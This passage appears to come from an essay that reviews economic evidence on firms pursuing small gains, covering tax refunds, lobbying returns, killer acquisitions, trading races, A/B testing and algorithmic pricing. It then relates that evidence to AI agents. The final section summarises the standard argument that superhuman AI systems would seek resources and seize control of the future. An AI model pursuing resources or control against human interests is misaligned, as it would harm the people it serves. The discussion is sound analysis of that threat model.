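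The free audit removed the cost of finding these gains, but plants still had to carry out the work. Their reasons for refusing included a lack of staff and the risk of disrupting production, which the engineers' estimates could easily leave out. Two days of a production manager's time might cost $1,000, which wouldn't change the result for an average project, but a stopped production line could cost more than the project would save.

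### Tax refunds that companies did not claim

Claiming a tax refund requires no new equipment and poses no risk to production. For many years, an American company that made a loss could use it either to reclaim tax paid on earlier profits or to reduce tax on later ones. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (2021), Eric Zwick used 1.2 million observations from corporate tax returns and found that only 37 percent of eligible companies claimed the refund.

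A company that didn't claim might lose only part of the sum. Suppose it paid 25 percent tax on a profit of $60,000 last year and lost $60,000 this year. It could claim $15,000 now. If it instead used the loss to save $15,000 in tax three years later, the saving would be worth about $11,900 today at a discount rate of 8 percent, so waiting would cost it about $3,100. If it never made another profit, it would lose all $15,000. But to claim, the company would have to pay an accountant, and it might worry about attracting an audit.

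Zwick found that a simple comparison of costs and benefits couldn't explain why so few companies claimed the refund. He then examined companies that changed accountants, including some whose previous accountant had died or moved away. Small companies were more likely to claim after switching to a more sophisticated accountant. An accountant's death has little to do with a client's need for a refund, so these cases are stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose different accountants. The results suggest that many owners missed the refund because their accountant didn't know about it or didn't think the extra form was worth the trouble.

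### Searching after a bad year

None of these records shows whether companies had stopped looking because they were satisfied. If they had, their behavior should change when results fall below the aspiration level. Henrich Greve tested this prediction in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), a study of American radio stations. A station that changes its format, for example from country music to news, risks losing its current listeners. Greve estimated each station's aspiration level from its own past audience and its competitors' audiences.

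Stations became less likely to change format as their audience rose relative to these levels, and the decline was steeper above the aspiration level than below it. The change in slope is the most useful part of the result, since a maximizer would have no obvious reason to respond differently just because its audience had passed its rivals' average. The decline alone is less informative because a maximizer might also try something new after losing listeners, as the loss is evidence that the current format no longer works.

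In *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations* (2003), Greve found a similar pattern among large Japanese shipbuilders. When their returns fell short of the aspiration level, they spent more on research and were more willing to launch innovations. This fits Cyert and March's account, in which firms start searching when they have a problem. But Greve had to estimate the aspiration levels, and a different method would put some companies on the other side of them. New ship designs and radio formats are also large gambles. A shipbuilder that postpones a risky design in a good year might still switch to a paint supplier that charges 1 percent less.

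Profit targets can make very small gains matter. In a 1997 study, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found that surprisingly few American companies reported small losses and surprisingly many reported small profits. Apparently, some companies that were just short of breaking even found the money or adjusted their accounts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 executives for a 2005 study. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. These executives were willing to reduce the company's value for small amounts of reported profit, partly because investors' reactions and their own careers depended on the target.

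Prices can also follow aspiration levels. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 German used-car dealers and found that nearly all followed some version of the same rule: set a price, keep it for a fixed time, and lower it if the car hasn't sold. Simon's house seller follows a very similar rule. But a maximizer unsure what buyers would pay would also start high and come down. The dealers' rule describes how they search for a price, but it doesn't establish that they would turn down an easy way to earn more.

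### Slack and new ideas

Slack can let managers ignore savings, but it can also give them the time and money to experiment. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati examined which effect is stronger. They surveyed managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies, asking how much a department's output would fall if it lost 10 percent of its staff's time or of its budget. They treated a smaller expected drop as a sign of more slack.

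Innovation was most valuable in departments with moderate slack and less valuable in those with very little or a great deal. Nohria and Gulati explain that more slack encourages people to experiment but makes them less disciplined about choosing and dropping projects. On this account, a department with no spare time misses improvements because nobody is free to work on them, much as if deciding took a lot of effort. Too much slack removes the pressure to look for improvements, which is closer to satisficing.

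The survey can't establish that slack caused these differences. A successful innovation may create slack by letting a department do the same work with fewer people, and a talented manager may both win a generous budget and have good ideas. The same managers reported both their slack and their innovations. A manager who says that losing a tenth of the budget would be a disaster may run a lean department or may be exaggerating to protect the budget.

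## Cash reserves, political influence and buying rivals

A department head who exaggerates the harm from a budget cut is protecting money she may need later, and whole companies can protect themselves in similar ways. Cash, political influence and weaker rivals help a firm whatever it sells, much as resources and safety help almost any agent according to the convergence thesis. But each of them costs money, so a profit-maximizing firm would pursue them only until spending another dollar on them brought in less than a dollar.

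### How much cash is enough

In a 2009 study of the growth in American companies' cash holdings, Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz found that cash and easily sold securities rose from 10.5 percent of the average American industrial firm's assets in 1980 to 23.2 percent in 2006. By then, the average firm could have paid off all its debts with its cash.

A reserve lets a firm pay its bills and fund good projects when earnings fall and borrowing is expensive. Suppose holding another $1 million costs a firm $20,000 a year in forgone returns and saves it $200,000 in any year it runs short. The extra million is worth holding if the chance of running short that year is above 10 percent. Each added million makes a shortage less likely, so at some point the firm should stop adding to its reserve, as the profit maximizer does in Dutta and Radner's model of survival. If its earnings become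 less predictable, the firm should hold more.

Bates, Kahle and Stulz found that firms' cash flows had become riskier, and that cash holdings had risen most in the industries where risk had risen most. Firms also held smaller inventories and did more research, which is hard to borrow against and expensive to interrupt.

Managers may also want cash for their own benefit, because a large reserve makes their jobs safer and spares them from asking investors for money. If this were the main motive, firms whose managers are hard to remove should hold the most cash, whereas cash held as a precaution should depend on risk. Bates, Kahle and Stulz found no consistent evidence that agency conflict had contributed to the increase in cash holdings. Jarrad Harford, Sattar Mansi and William Maxwell found in 2008 that American firms with weaker shareholder rights held less cash, apparently because their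 managers quickly spent it on acquisitions and other investments. Investors seem to expect this spending, since Amy Dittmar and Jan Mahrt-Smith estimated in 2007 that the stock market valued a dollar of cash at a poorly governed firm at 42 to 88 cents. Self-interest seems to affect how managers spend cash more than how much they save.

A later study, *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, puts the cash and securities of non-financial companies at close to $4 trillion. Some of the increase was due more to tax than to caution. Until 2018, American companies could generally put off paying US tax on foreign profits by keeping the money abroad. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) reports that they had nearly $1 trillion in cash overseas by 2013.

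That law temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits, which provided a test of why companies were holding the money. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes found that for every extra dollar companies brought home, they paid out 60 to 92 cents more to shareholders. If these companies had been short of reserves, they would probably have kept more of the money.

### Why companies spend so little on politics

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth to companies. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the amount was still small relative to the value of those decisions.

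| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Government money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts in 2000 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies in 1999 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports in 2000 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports in a 2002 law |

The contributions include donations from employees, so they probably overstate how much the industries deliberately invested. The defense comparison exaggerates the stakes, because contractors have to pay to build what they sell. But even if they kept only 5 percent of the $134 billion as profit, they would have earned about 500 times what they gave.

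Companies could legally have given more. A company could set up a political action committee (PAC), which collected voluntary donations, mostly from managers, and could give each candidate up to $10,000 per two-year election cycle. The average corporate PAC contribution to a legislator was about $1,400, and only 4 percent of all PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the limit. Of the 500 American companies with the highest revenue, 40 percent had no PAC.

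Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that companies gave little because they got little in return. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affected votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive of donors' positions. In their own analysis, they compared how each legislator's votes and contributions from companies and unions changed over time. They found no effect from contributions, and a legislator's party mattered far more.

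Candidates could also raise money from individuals, who gave about $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in donations averaging about $115. When a race was close and candidates needed more, most of the additional money came from individuals. A candidate who can raise another $10,000 from a hundred supporters has little reason to change a vote in exchange for the same amount from a company.

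On this account, most donors give to politics for much the same reasons that they give to charity. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that 94 top executives gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to political campaigns, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns overall. That fits personal enthusiasm better than calculated investment. Companies still seem to have wanted influence, because interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions. A company can use lobbyists to persuade officials to support a particular clause in a bill.

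### What a 22,000 percent return measures

Researchers can estimate the return on lobbying for a tax break because companies disclose how much tax they saved. A 2004 US law cut the tax rate on foreign profits that companies brought home, from 35 percent to at most 5.25 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) estimated that companies lobbying for this provision saved more than $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying, a return of 22,000 percent.

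The study identified 93 companies that lobbied for the provision, spending $282.7 million and saving $62.5 billion, according to *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), a blog post that quotes the study's introduction. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion, according to the university's announcement, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

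This is an average return, the total saving divided by the total spending. A company deciding whether to spend more needs to know its marginal return, which is what one more dollar would add and can be very different. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe a 1985 vote on sugar subsidies in which, by one estimate, the industry's contributions of $192,000 raised support from 203 votes to 267. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years, so the average return was about $26,000 per dollar. But the industry needed only 207 of the 413 votes. At $3,000 a vote, the four votes it was missing would have cost $12,000, and the other $180,000 only widened its margin. The industry couldn't have known this in advance and had good reason to want some votes to spare, but it would have gained nothing from doubling its contributions.

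The 2004 tax break also benefited companies that hadn't lobbied for it. Alexander and colleagues studied 476 companies that brought money home and identified 93 as having lobbied for the break. The other 383 brought home about $90 billion and may have saved up to $27 billion in tax on it. Any one of the 93 might also have received its saving if it had left the lobbying to the others.

This gives each company a reason to spend too little. Suppose ten companies would each save $100 million if a bill passed, and a $10 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The campaign is worth $50 million to the ten together but only $5 million to each, so no company would pay for it alone, although all ten would benefit from sharing the cost. The coalition that more than 50 multinationals formed in 2004 to lobby for the tax break may have reduced this problem.

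The average also leaves out failed campaigns. Chen and colleagues explain that large budget deficits left little chance of a corporate tax cut until a trade ruling led Congress to repeal an export subsidy, freeing about $50 billion. Companies lobbying for the same tax break two years earlier would probably have got nothing. If only one campaign in ten succeeded and the others cost as much, a return of $220 per dollar on the successful one would average $22 across all ten.

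Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return. They used each company's circumstances, including how conservative its closest ally in Congress was, to predict how much it would increase its political spending. A company whose ally already favored tax cuts should have had less need to spend. They compared the predicted increase with the amount of money each company brought home. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the average return. They designed their method to give an upper bound, partly because lobbying in earlier years may have contributed to the law.

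Even a return of $32 per dollar of lobbying may be far more than an additional dollar would have earned. The law offered every company the same low rate, so a company could increase its own saving only by making the law more likely to pass or by getting terms that suited it better. Companies with more money abroad also had more reason to lobby, and no statistical method is certain to remove the effect of that link from the estimate.

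Stock prices offer another measure of lobbying's value to companies. In January 2006, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scandal threatened to reduce lobbyists' influence. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) found that companies lost about $1.2 million in market value around the time of the plea for each additional $100,000 they had spent on lobbying over the previous three years. Investors apparently considered lobbying valuable, but the loss reflects all the future benefits they expected to disappear, including any that came from unethical practices.

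Another study, reported in Mother Jones' *New Study*, found almost no connection between political spending and company performance, except in banking and finance, but found that executives' pay rose with political spending. This suggests an agency conflict in which managers lobby partly for their own benefit. If so, some companies may spend too much on politics while others miss worthwhile opportunities.

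### Why most companies never start

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied in any of those years, and those that did had about four times the sales of the others. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

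Kerr and colleagues attribute this persistence to the cost of getting started. A company has to find a lobbyist, explain its business to them, learn complicated rules and build relationships with officials. It should start when the profit it expects from lobbying this year, plus the value of being able to continue without paying the entry cost again, exceeds that cost. Once it has started, it may sensibly keep lobbying through a year when Congress is considering nothing that affects it. Companies also seem to start small. The median newcomer spent $74,000 in its first year and around $200,000 annually in later years.

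Persistence alone doesn't show that entry costs matter, because the same large companies might have reason to lobby every year. Kerr and colleagues therefore adjusted for company size, research spending and other differences, and still found that having lobbied the year before raised the chance of lobbying by about 65 percentage points.

A sharp drop in the yearly limit on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, provided a more direct test. The limit fell in 2004 because an earlier law had expired. Companies that already lobbied on other issues began lobbying on immigration, while those that didn't lobby stayed out, even if they depended heavily on the visas. The visas were presumably worth about as much to similar companies in both groups, so the difference suggests that the cost of starting to lobby kept companies out.

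Entry costs are a convincing reason to ignore a small gain from lobbying, but less so if the true return is close to Chen and colleagues' estimate of $32 per dollar. At that rate, a first-year budget of $74,000 would bring in about $2.4 million, enough to pay for a great deal of learning and hiring. Either most companies would earn much less than the multinationals did in 2004, or many are missing a large gain. Smaller companies do have the cheaper option of joining a group such as the US Chamber of Commerce, where 96 percent of members had 100 or fewer employees, according to its website.

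Universities are similarly split between those that lobby and those that don't. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* examines how universities lobby Congress for research grants. Among universities represented by a member of a committee that allocates the money, those that lobbied spent amounts consistent with stopping when another dollar would no longer pay for itself. But the large majority of universities with such a representative did not lobby at all. Organizations that start lobbying may therefore spend close to the best amount, even though many similar organizations never start.

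### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Federal lobbying spending reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The Hilltop (2026) reports that the increase over 2024 was the largest since quarterly disclosures began. But the 2025 total was a little under 0.02 percent of national output, about the same share as the $3 billion that Ansolabehere and colleagues report for 1997 and 1998 combined. Both totals are approximate. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains that lobbying firms and the companies that lobby both file reports, so anyone adding them up has to avoid counting the same payment twice.

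Firms spent more on lobbying when more was at stake. Lobbying reports on trade increased by 42 percent in 2025, as the government imposed new tariffs. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, one lobbyist said that chief executives had begun calling about trade themselves. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying by nearly 70 percent that year. Spending by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced possible stricter regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

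Even the biggest spenders devote little of their revenue to lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). At that rate it would spend about $24 million a year, less than 0.02 percent of its revenue. Companies also spend on elections. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* puts federal corporate political spending in the 2026 midterms at a record $646 million.

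### Buying a rival's drug to stop it

A company can also protect its profits by buying a future competitor and closing it down. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this in the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can track each drug's development even after it changes owners.

Both sides can gain from such a deal. Suppose an established drug will earn its maker $100 million over its remaining life. A startup is developing a similar drug that would cost $15 million to finish and earn $40 million, so the project is worth $25 million to the startup. Competition from the new drug would cut the established drug's earnings to $50 million. If the established company owned and sold both drugs, it might earn $110 million, or $95 million after the cost of finishing the new one. It would earn more, $100 million, by dropping the new drug. Since competition would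 cost the established company $50 million, both companies would gain if it bought the project for between $25 million and $50 million. Patients would lose a treatment and pay more for the one that remained.

Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired drug projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. The difference was concentrated in markets with little competition and was larger when the buyer's patents had a long time left, as the example would predict. If several similar drugs were already on sale, the established company would have less profit to protect, and another competitor might cost it only $5 million, too little to justify paying the startup $25 million.

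Companies have innocent reasons to drop an overlapping project. They may keep only the more promising of two similar drugs, or buy a startup for its scientists or its technology. Cunningham and colleagues tested these explanations and concluded that choosing the best project could not account for the result. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of pharmaceutical acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were made to end competition.

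That share is small partly because most acquisitions don't include a project that competes with one of the buyer's own. If companies never develop the projects they buy to kill, and develop their other overlapping purchases at the usual rate, the 23.4 percent drop would imply that almost a quarter of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Most buyers of competing drugs apparently had a better use for them than shutting them down.

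The timing and size of these deals show that buyers pay attention to the law. In the United States, companies must notify antitrust officials before completing an acquisition above a certain size. *Killer Acquisitions* reports that killer acquisitions were disproportionately common just below that threshold. A buyer that keeps a deal slightly smaller to avoid scrutiny is responding to a small difference in price that could decide whether officials block the deal.

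### Where the pursuit stops

Many more firms build cash reserves than seek political influence or buy rivals to remove them, and the costs help explain why. A firm can save one dollar at a time and keep the whole benefit, so it can make small adjustments as its risks change. The evidence on cash suggests that firms do this. A firm that starts lobbying must pay an entry cost for a benefit it may have to share with its competitors, and removing a rival requires buying an entire project or company. Most firms take these larger steps only when they have a lot to gain, and many don't even then.

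Few firms seem to pursue any of these subgoals without limit. Multinationals paid out most of the cash they brought home, the sugar industry had little use for more votes, and a drug company gains little by closing one of many rivals. But other people impose some of the limits on lobbying and acquisitions. Individual donors make companies' contributions less important to candidates, and antitrust officials can block a merger. The cluster of drug company acquisitions just below the review threshold suggests that some companies would buy more rivals if nobody reviewed the deals.

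## Trading, online testing and automated pricing

Companies seldom decide to start lobbying or buy a rival, and each decision can take months. By contrast, some companies in share trading, online services and petrol retailing make choices that are each worth little but are repeated thousands or millions of times.

### Racing for £2

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell 400 shares at £10.00 each. A related price then jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth half a penny more than the offer price. Traders call the old offer a stale quote. Every firm with fast computers sees the jump at almost the same moment, and the stock exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The first firm to buy the shares gains £2, and the others get nothing. If the seller cancels the offer before anyone buys, none of them gains anything.

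Ordinary market records show only successful orders, so researchers couldn't use them to see who had lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second sender to be reacting to the first.

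| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share of the 100 largest companies | 537 |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Average gain from winning a race | About £2 |
| Races per day in all 350 companies' shares | About 71,000 |
| Total gain per day | £132,378 |

Chance can't explain these races. If messages had arrived at random, a typical top-100 stock would have had about four such coincidences a day.

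Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year across all British share trading. The estimate ranges from about £30 million to about £100 million, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. If share markets elsewhere worked like London's, the worldwide total in 2018 was about $5 billion.

No firm would pay someone to spend even a few minutes on a £2 gain, but a firm buys speed once and uses it in every race. The London exchange has 71,000 races a day, or almost 18 million a year. A firm that won another 5 percent of them would gain about £1.65 million a year, enough to pay for several engineers and a lot of equipment.

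Firms have spent large sums to trade a few milliseconds faster. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, describes a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, completed in 2010 at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 milliseconds. The paper also estimates that one kind of trade, between contracts on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, was worth about $75 million a year. Traders who always got there first would earn back the cost of the cable in four years from that trade alone.

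Most firms lose very little by setting a slightly wrong price, but a trader who is slightly too slow loses the whole trade to a faster rival. This also makes it hard for any one firm to stop investing in speed. Suppose six equally fast firms share £60 million a year, so each earns £10 million. One spends £3 million on faster equipment and doubles its share to £20 million. The other five then buy the same equipment, and each firm is back to £10 million but has spent £3 million. A firm that did not buy it would win almost nothing once the others had it.

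The races depend on the exchange processing messages one at a time. If the exchange collected orders for a fraction of a second and processed them together, a 5-microsecond lead would usually be worthless.

Even these traders left one small advantage unused. Because of tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers, the message that arrived second won about 4 percent of races. A firm could have improved its odds by sending the same order through several accounts. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that any firm did this, and their best guess is that firms held back because the exchange would easily have noticed.

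Most market participants don't race seriously. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both wins and losses, and they often won at the expense of slower participants. The total gain from races was 0.0042 percent of the value of all trading, or 42 pence for every £10,000. That is too little to matter to someone who trades £10,000 of shares a year, but it might matter to a fund that trades £10 billion, which would lose £420,000 at the same rate.

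### Testing changes of a fraction of a percent

Online companies look for small gains by running A/B tests, in which they randomly show some users a new version of a page and others the old one. Microsoft alone now runs about 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

Drawing on testing at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in the chapter *Introduction and Motivation* that most successful changes improve a company's main measures by only 0.1 to 2 percent. Several hundred people at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had the job of improving a single measure of search quality by 2 percent a year. If there were 200 of them, they would need to contribute an average of 0.01 percent per person a year.

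Such small gains can pay for themselves because Bing is so large. In 2012, its engineers found that showing results 10 milliseconds sooner brought in enough money to employ an engineer for a year. By 2015, 4 milliseconds was enough. Faster pages had a somewhat smaller percentage effect on revenue by then, but Bing's revenue had grown so much that each millisecond was worth more. Adjusting the colors on Bing's pages added over $10 million a year in the United States.

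Small gains can also add up. Bing's advertising revenue grew by 15 to 25 percent a year, mostly through monthly packages of small improvements. Twelve packages that each added 1.5 percent would produce growth of about 20 percent. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over 18 months raised bookings by 6 percent in total. The average successful test added 0.3 percent, so about 20 of the 250 must have succeeded.

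Testing is useful partly because people are bad at predicting which changes will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to, and for well-developed products such as Bing and Google the share was closer to 10 to 20 percent. A company that adopted every small change that seemed promising, without testing it, could easily make its product worse.

### How many users it takes to detect a 0.1 percent gain

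Field experiments with a few hundred firms can't detect a 1 percent change in profit. A website has many more people to study, but the same formula applies: each group needs about 16s²/d² users, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. If a share p of visitors buy something, s² is p(1 − p). A relative change of 0.1 percent means that d is 0.001p, so the number of users in each group is about

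16,000,000 × (1 − p)/p.

| Share of visitors who take the action | Users per group to detect a 1 percent change | Users per group to detect a 0.1 percent change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.04 million | 304 million |
| 10 percent | 1.44 million | 144 million |
| 50 percent | 160,000 | 16 million |

A shop that sells to 5 percent of its visitors would need 608 million people across both test groups to detect a 0.1 percent improvement in sales. It would do better to measure something more visitors do, such as clicking on any product, if that reliably leads to sales.

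Even Bing barely had enough users to run such a test on revenue. In a 2014 talk, Kohavi calculated that detecting a 0.1 percent change in Bing's American revenue, worth $2 million a year, would take 80 million users. Bing had about 100 million American users a month. Companies make better use of a limited number of users by including each person in many tests at once and by analyzing only the people who saw a change.

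Some gains are too small for almost anyone to confirm. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements increased clicks by 55 percent in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with more than 7.1 million users. Their best estimate was a 0.21 percent increase, and they couldn't rule out no effect. If both designs cost the same, a profit maximizer would choose whichever seemed slightly better, without waiting for proof. But changing an existing site takes an engineer's time, and Kohavi and colleagues doubt that companies should put this change ahead of more promising ones.

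Companies that run thousands of tests also find gains that don't exist. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a company uses the usual statistical standards. In 1,000 tests, it would detect about 80 of the 100 good ideas, but about 22 of the other 900 would look like improvements by chance, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes would be false. Bing therefore tests a successful change again before crediting the team that made it.

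### Many small tests or a few large ones

Even Bing has a limited number of users, so it has to choose between measuring a few ideas precisely and many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the better choice depends on how much rarer large improvements are than small ones.

Suppose Bing replaces one test on 20 million users with four tests of different ideas on 5 million users each. Because each test has a quarter of the users, the smallest effect it can detect is twice as large. The change is worthwhile if effects that large are common enough.

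Suppose that the chance of an idea having an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. When a is 3, doubling the required effect makes suitable ideas eight times rarer. Bing would test four times as many ideas and find half as many improvements, each about twice as large, so it would gain nothing overall. In general, the total gain changes by a factor of

4 × (1/2ᵃ) × 2 = 2³⁻ᵃ.

Smaller tests are therefore better when a is below 3, as long as the company has enough ideas to test. In a 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, Azevedo and colleagues estimated a from 1,466 tests at Bing that averaged about 19 million users each. They put a at about 1.15 for the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. At that value, four smaller tests would together produce about 3.6 times the gain of one large test. They concluded that Bing's tests were too large, and that it could test 20 percent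 more ideas just by no longer screening any out in advance.

A company that followed this advice would knowingly leave many small gains undetected. Azevedo and colleagues agree that such gains matter to Bing. The draft reports that a 1 percent improvement in successful searches was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so even 0.1 percent justified considerable work. But a test with enough users to confirm a 0.1 percent gain takes users away from other tests that could help Bing find a much larger one. A company can calculate this decision cost before it runs the test, whereas economists sometimes assume such costs afterward to explain why a firm did nothing.

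### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software lets a shop respond to small changes in the market without anyone deciding each price. It became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected the stations' margins.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing behavior had suddenly changed in ways typical of automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. A station might have adopted it because local conditions were already changing, and the effects of those conditions could be mistaken for effects of the software. To reduce this risk, they used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on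 one station's circumstances.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft reports an average increase of 9 percent for stations with competitors. In places with two stations, it reports no change when one adopted and a 28 percent increase when both did. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 28 percent increase adds 2.8 cents, which is less than 2 percent of the price but a large share of the station's earnings.

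The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had mainly helped each station match its prices to local demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day and earn 10 cents a litre, or €500 a day. One cuts its price by 1 cent a litre and takes 1,000 litres of daily sales from the other, so it earns €540 a day until the other matches the cut. After that, both earn €450 a day. If the match takes a week, the first station earns an extra €280 before its profit falls. If the other station's software matches the cut within an hour, the first station gains less than €2 and has little reason to cut its price.

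This example also shows why it might not be enough for one station to adopt the software. That station could still take customers from a slower rival, so it would still have a reason to cut prices. But we can't tell from a rise in margins exactly what the software did. In a 2023 article with the same title, Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, also discuss the possibility that rivals who buy software from the same supplier could coordinate through it.

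The software's value therefore depended on who else used it. The first station in its area to adopt it might have measured no benefit and concluded that the software wasn't worth having.

### When companies pursue small gains

The trading firms, online companies and petrol stations suggest five conditions that make a company more likely to pursue small gains.

The company can quickly measure what a different choice would have earned. A trader knows within seconds whether a trade made money, and a website can compare two versions of a page within a week or two. This condition may matter most, because even large and frequent decisions can go wrong without it. Texas power companies bid every hour but saw only what their own bids had earned. Supermarket chains seldom tried different prices in different stores, and eBay drew the wrong conclusions from its detailed click records until it switched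 off some ads.

Acting on a small gain takes little effort in these settings. Bing had already built its testing system, so running another test took little extra work. In trading, the computer that detects a stale quote also sends the order.

In trading, online testing and automated pricing, a company repeats a choice many times, or one choice affects many customers, so a gain of £2 or 0.1 percent can justify a large fixed cost.

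A trading race depends on having a close rival that will take the gain if the company doesn't. Such a rival matters less in online testing, where an extra 0.1 percent of revenue would have been worth $2 million to Bing whatever Google did. At the petrol stations, having a rival with the same software seems to have made price cuts less attractive, so close competition can also discourage a company from pursuing a small gain.

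In these settings, no employee who would lose from a change has to agree to it. At Amazon, a senior marketing executive forbade Greg Linden to continue working on a feature that recommended products based on a customer's shopping cart, fearing that it would distract people from paying. Linden tested it anyway, and the results were so good that Amazon launched it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu tell this story to show how badly people judge ideas, but it also shows that the launch depended on an employee being able to run a test despite the executive's objection.

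None of these studies varies one condition while keeping the others the same, so they don't show which conditions are necessary. The conditions tend to occur together, partly because companies create them. Bing built a testing system because it expected small improvements to be worth millions, and traders paid for faster connections because they expected to win more races. A retailer with $1 million in annual revenue might ignore a 0.1 percent gain even if it had the same software, because the gain would be worth only $1,000 a year. To separate the conditions, a researcher could give some randomly chosen teams in a large company easy access to testing and let other teams act on results without a manager's approval.

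### Larger gains that the same companies missed

In 2012, a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer noticed how easy it would be to try and tested it with a few days' work. The change increased Bing's revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, so the delay cost roughly $50 million. Bing had several hundred people working toward a 2 percent improvement in search quality, but it couldn't tell which of the hundreds of suggestions on its list would be worth far more.

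Bing's engineers also gave less weight to measures they considered more important. According to Azevedo and colleagues' draft, the engineers cared most about whether people would keep using Bing long term. But because tests rarely detected a change in long-run use, they based most decisions on short-run measures such as successful searches. The average test measured one of the long-run outcomes less than a fifth as precisely as successful searches. To match that precision, Bing would have needed about 30 times as many users, or nearly 600 million per test.

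Firms that rely on short-run measures can also choose the wrong change. A search engine could increase this month's revenue by filling its pages with ads, then lose users over the next two years. Bing guarded against this by weighing revenue against other measures, including how often people came back.

Some of a company's biggest decisions can't be tested. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of a merger, since a company can't compare the results of buying and not buying the same business. If it overpays by 1 percent for a $10 billion acquisition, it loses $100 million, about as much as the longer headlines earned Bing in a year.

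## What the evidence on firms implies for AI agents

Trading software already races for gains of £2, but people chose that task and built the software for it. An AI agent with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, has to find gains itself and decide which are worth taking. Firms have long had to do the same, but AI researchers disagree about how much we can learn about machines from firms.

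### Replacing "AI system" with "corporation"

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace sets out the usual argument for expecting a catastrophe from superhuman AI. According to this argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably be terrible for people, partly because almost any goal gives a system a reason to control more resources. The systems would also be capable of taking control of the future.

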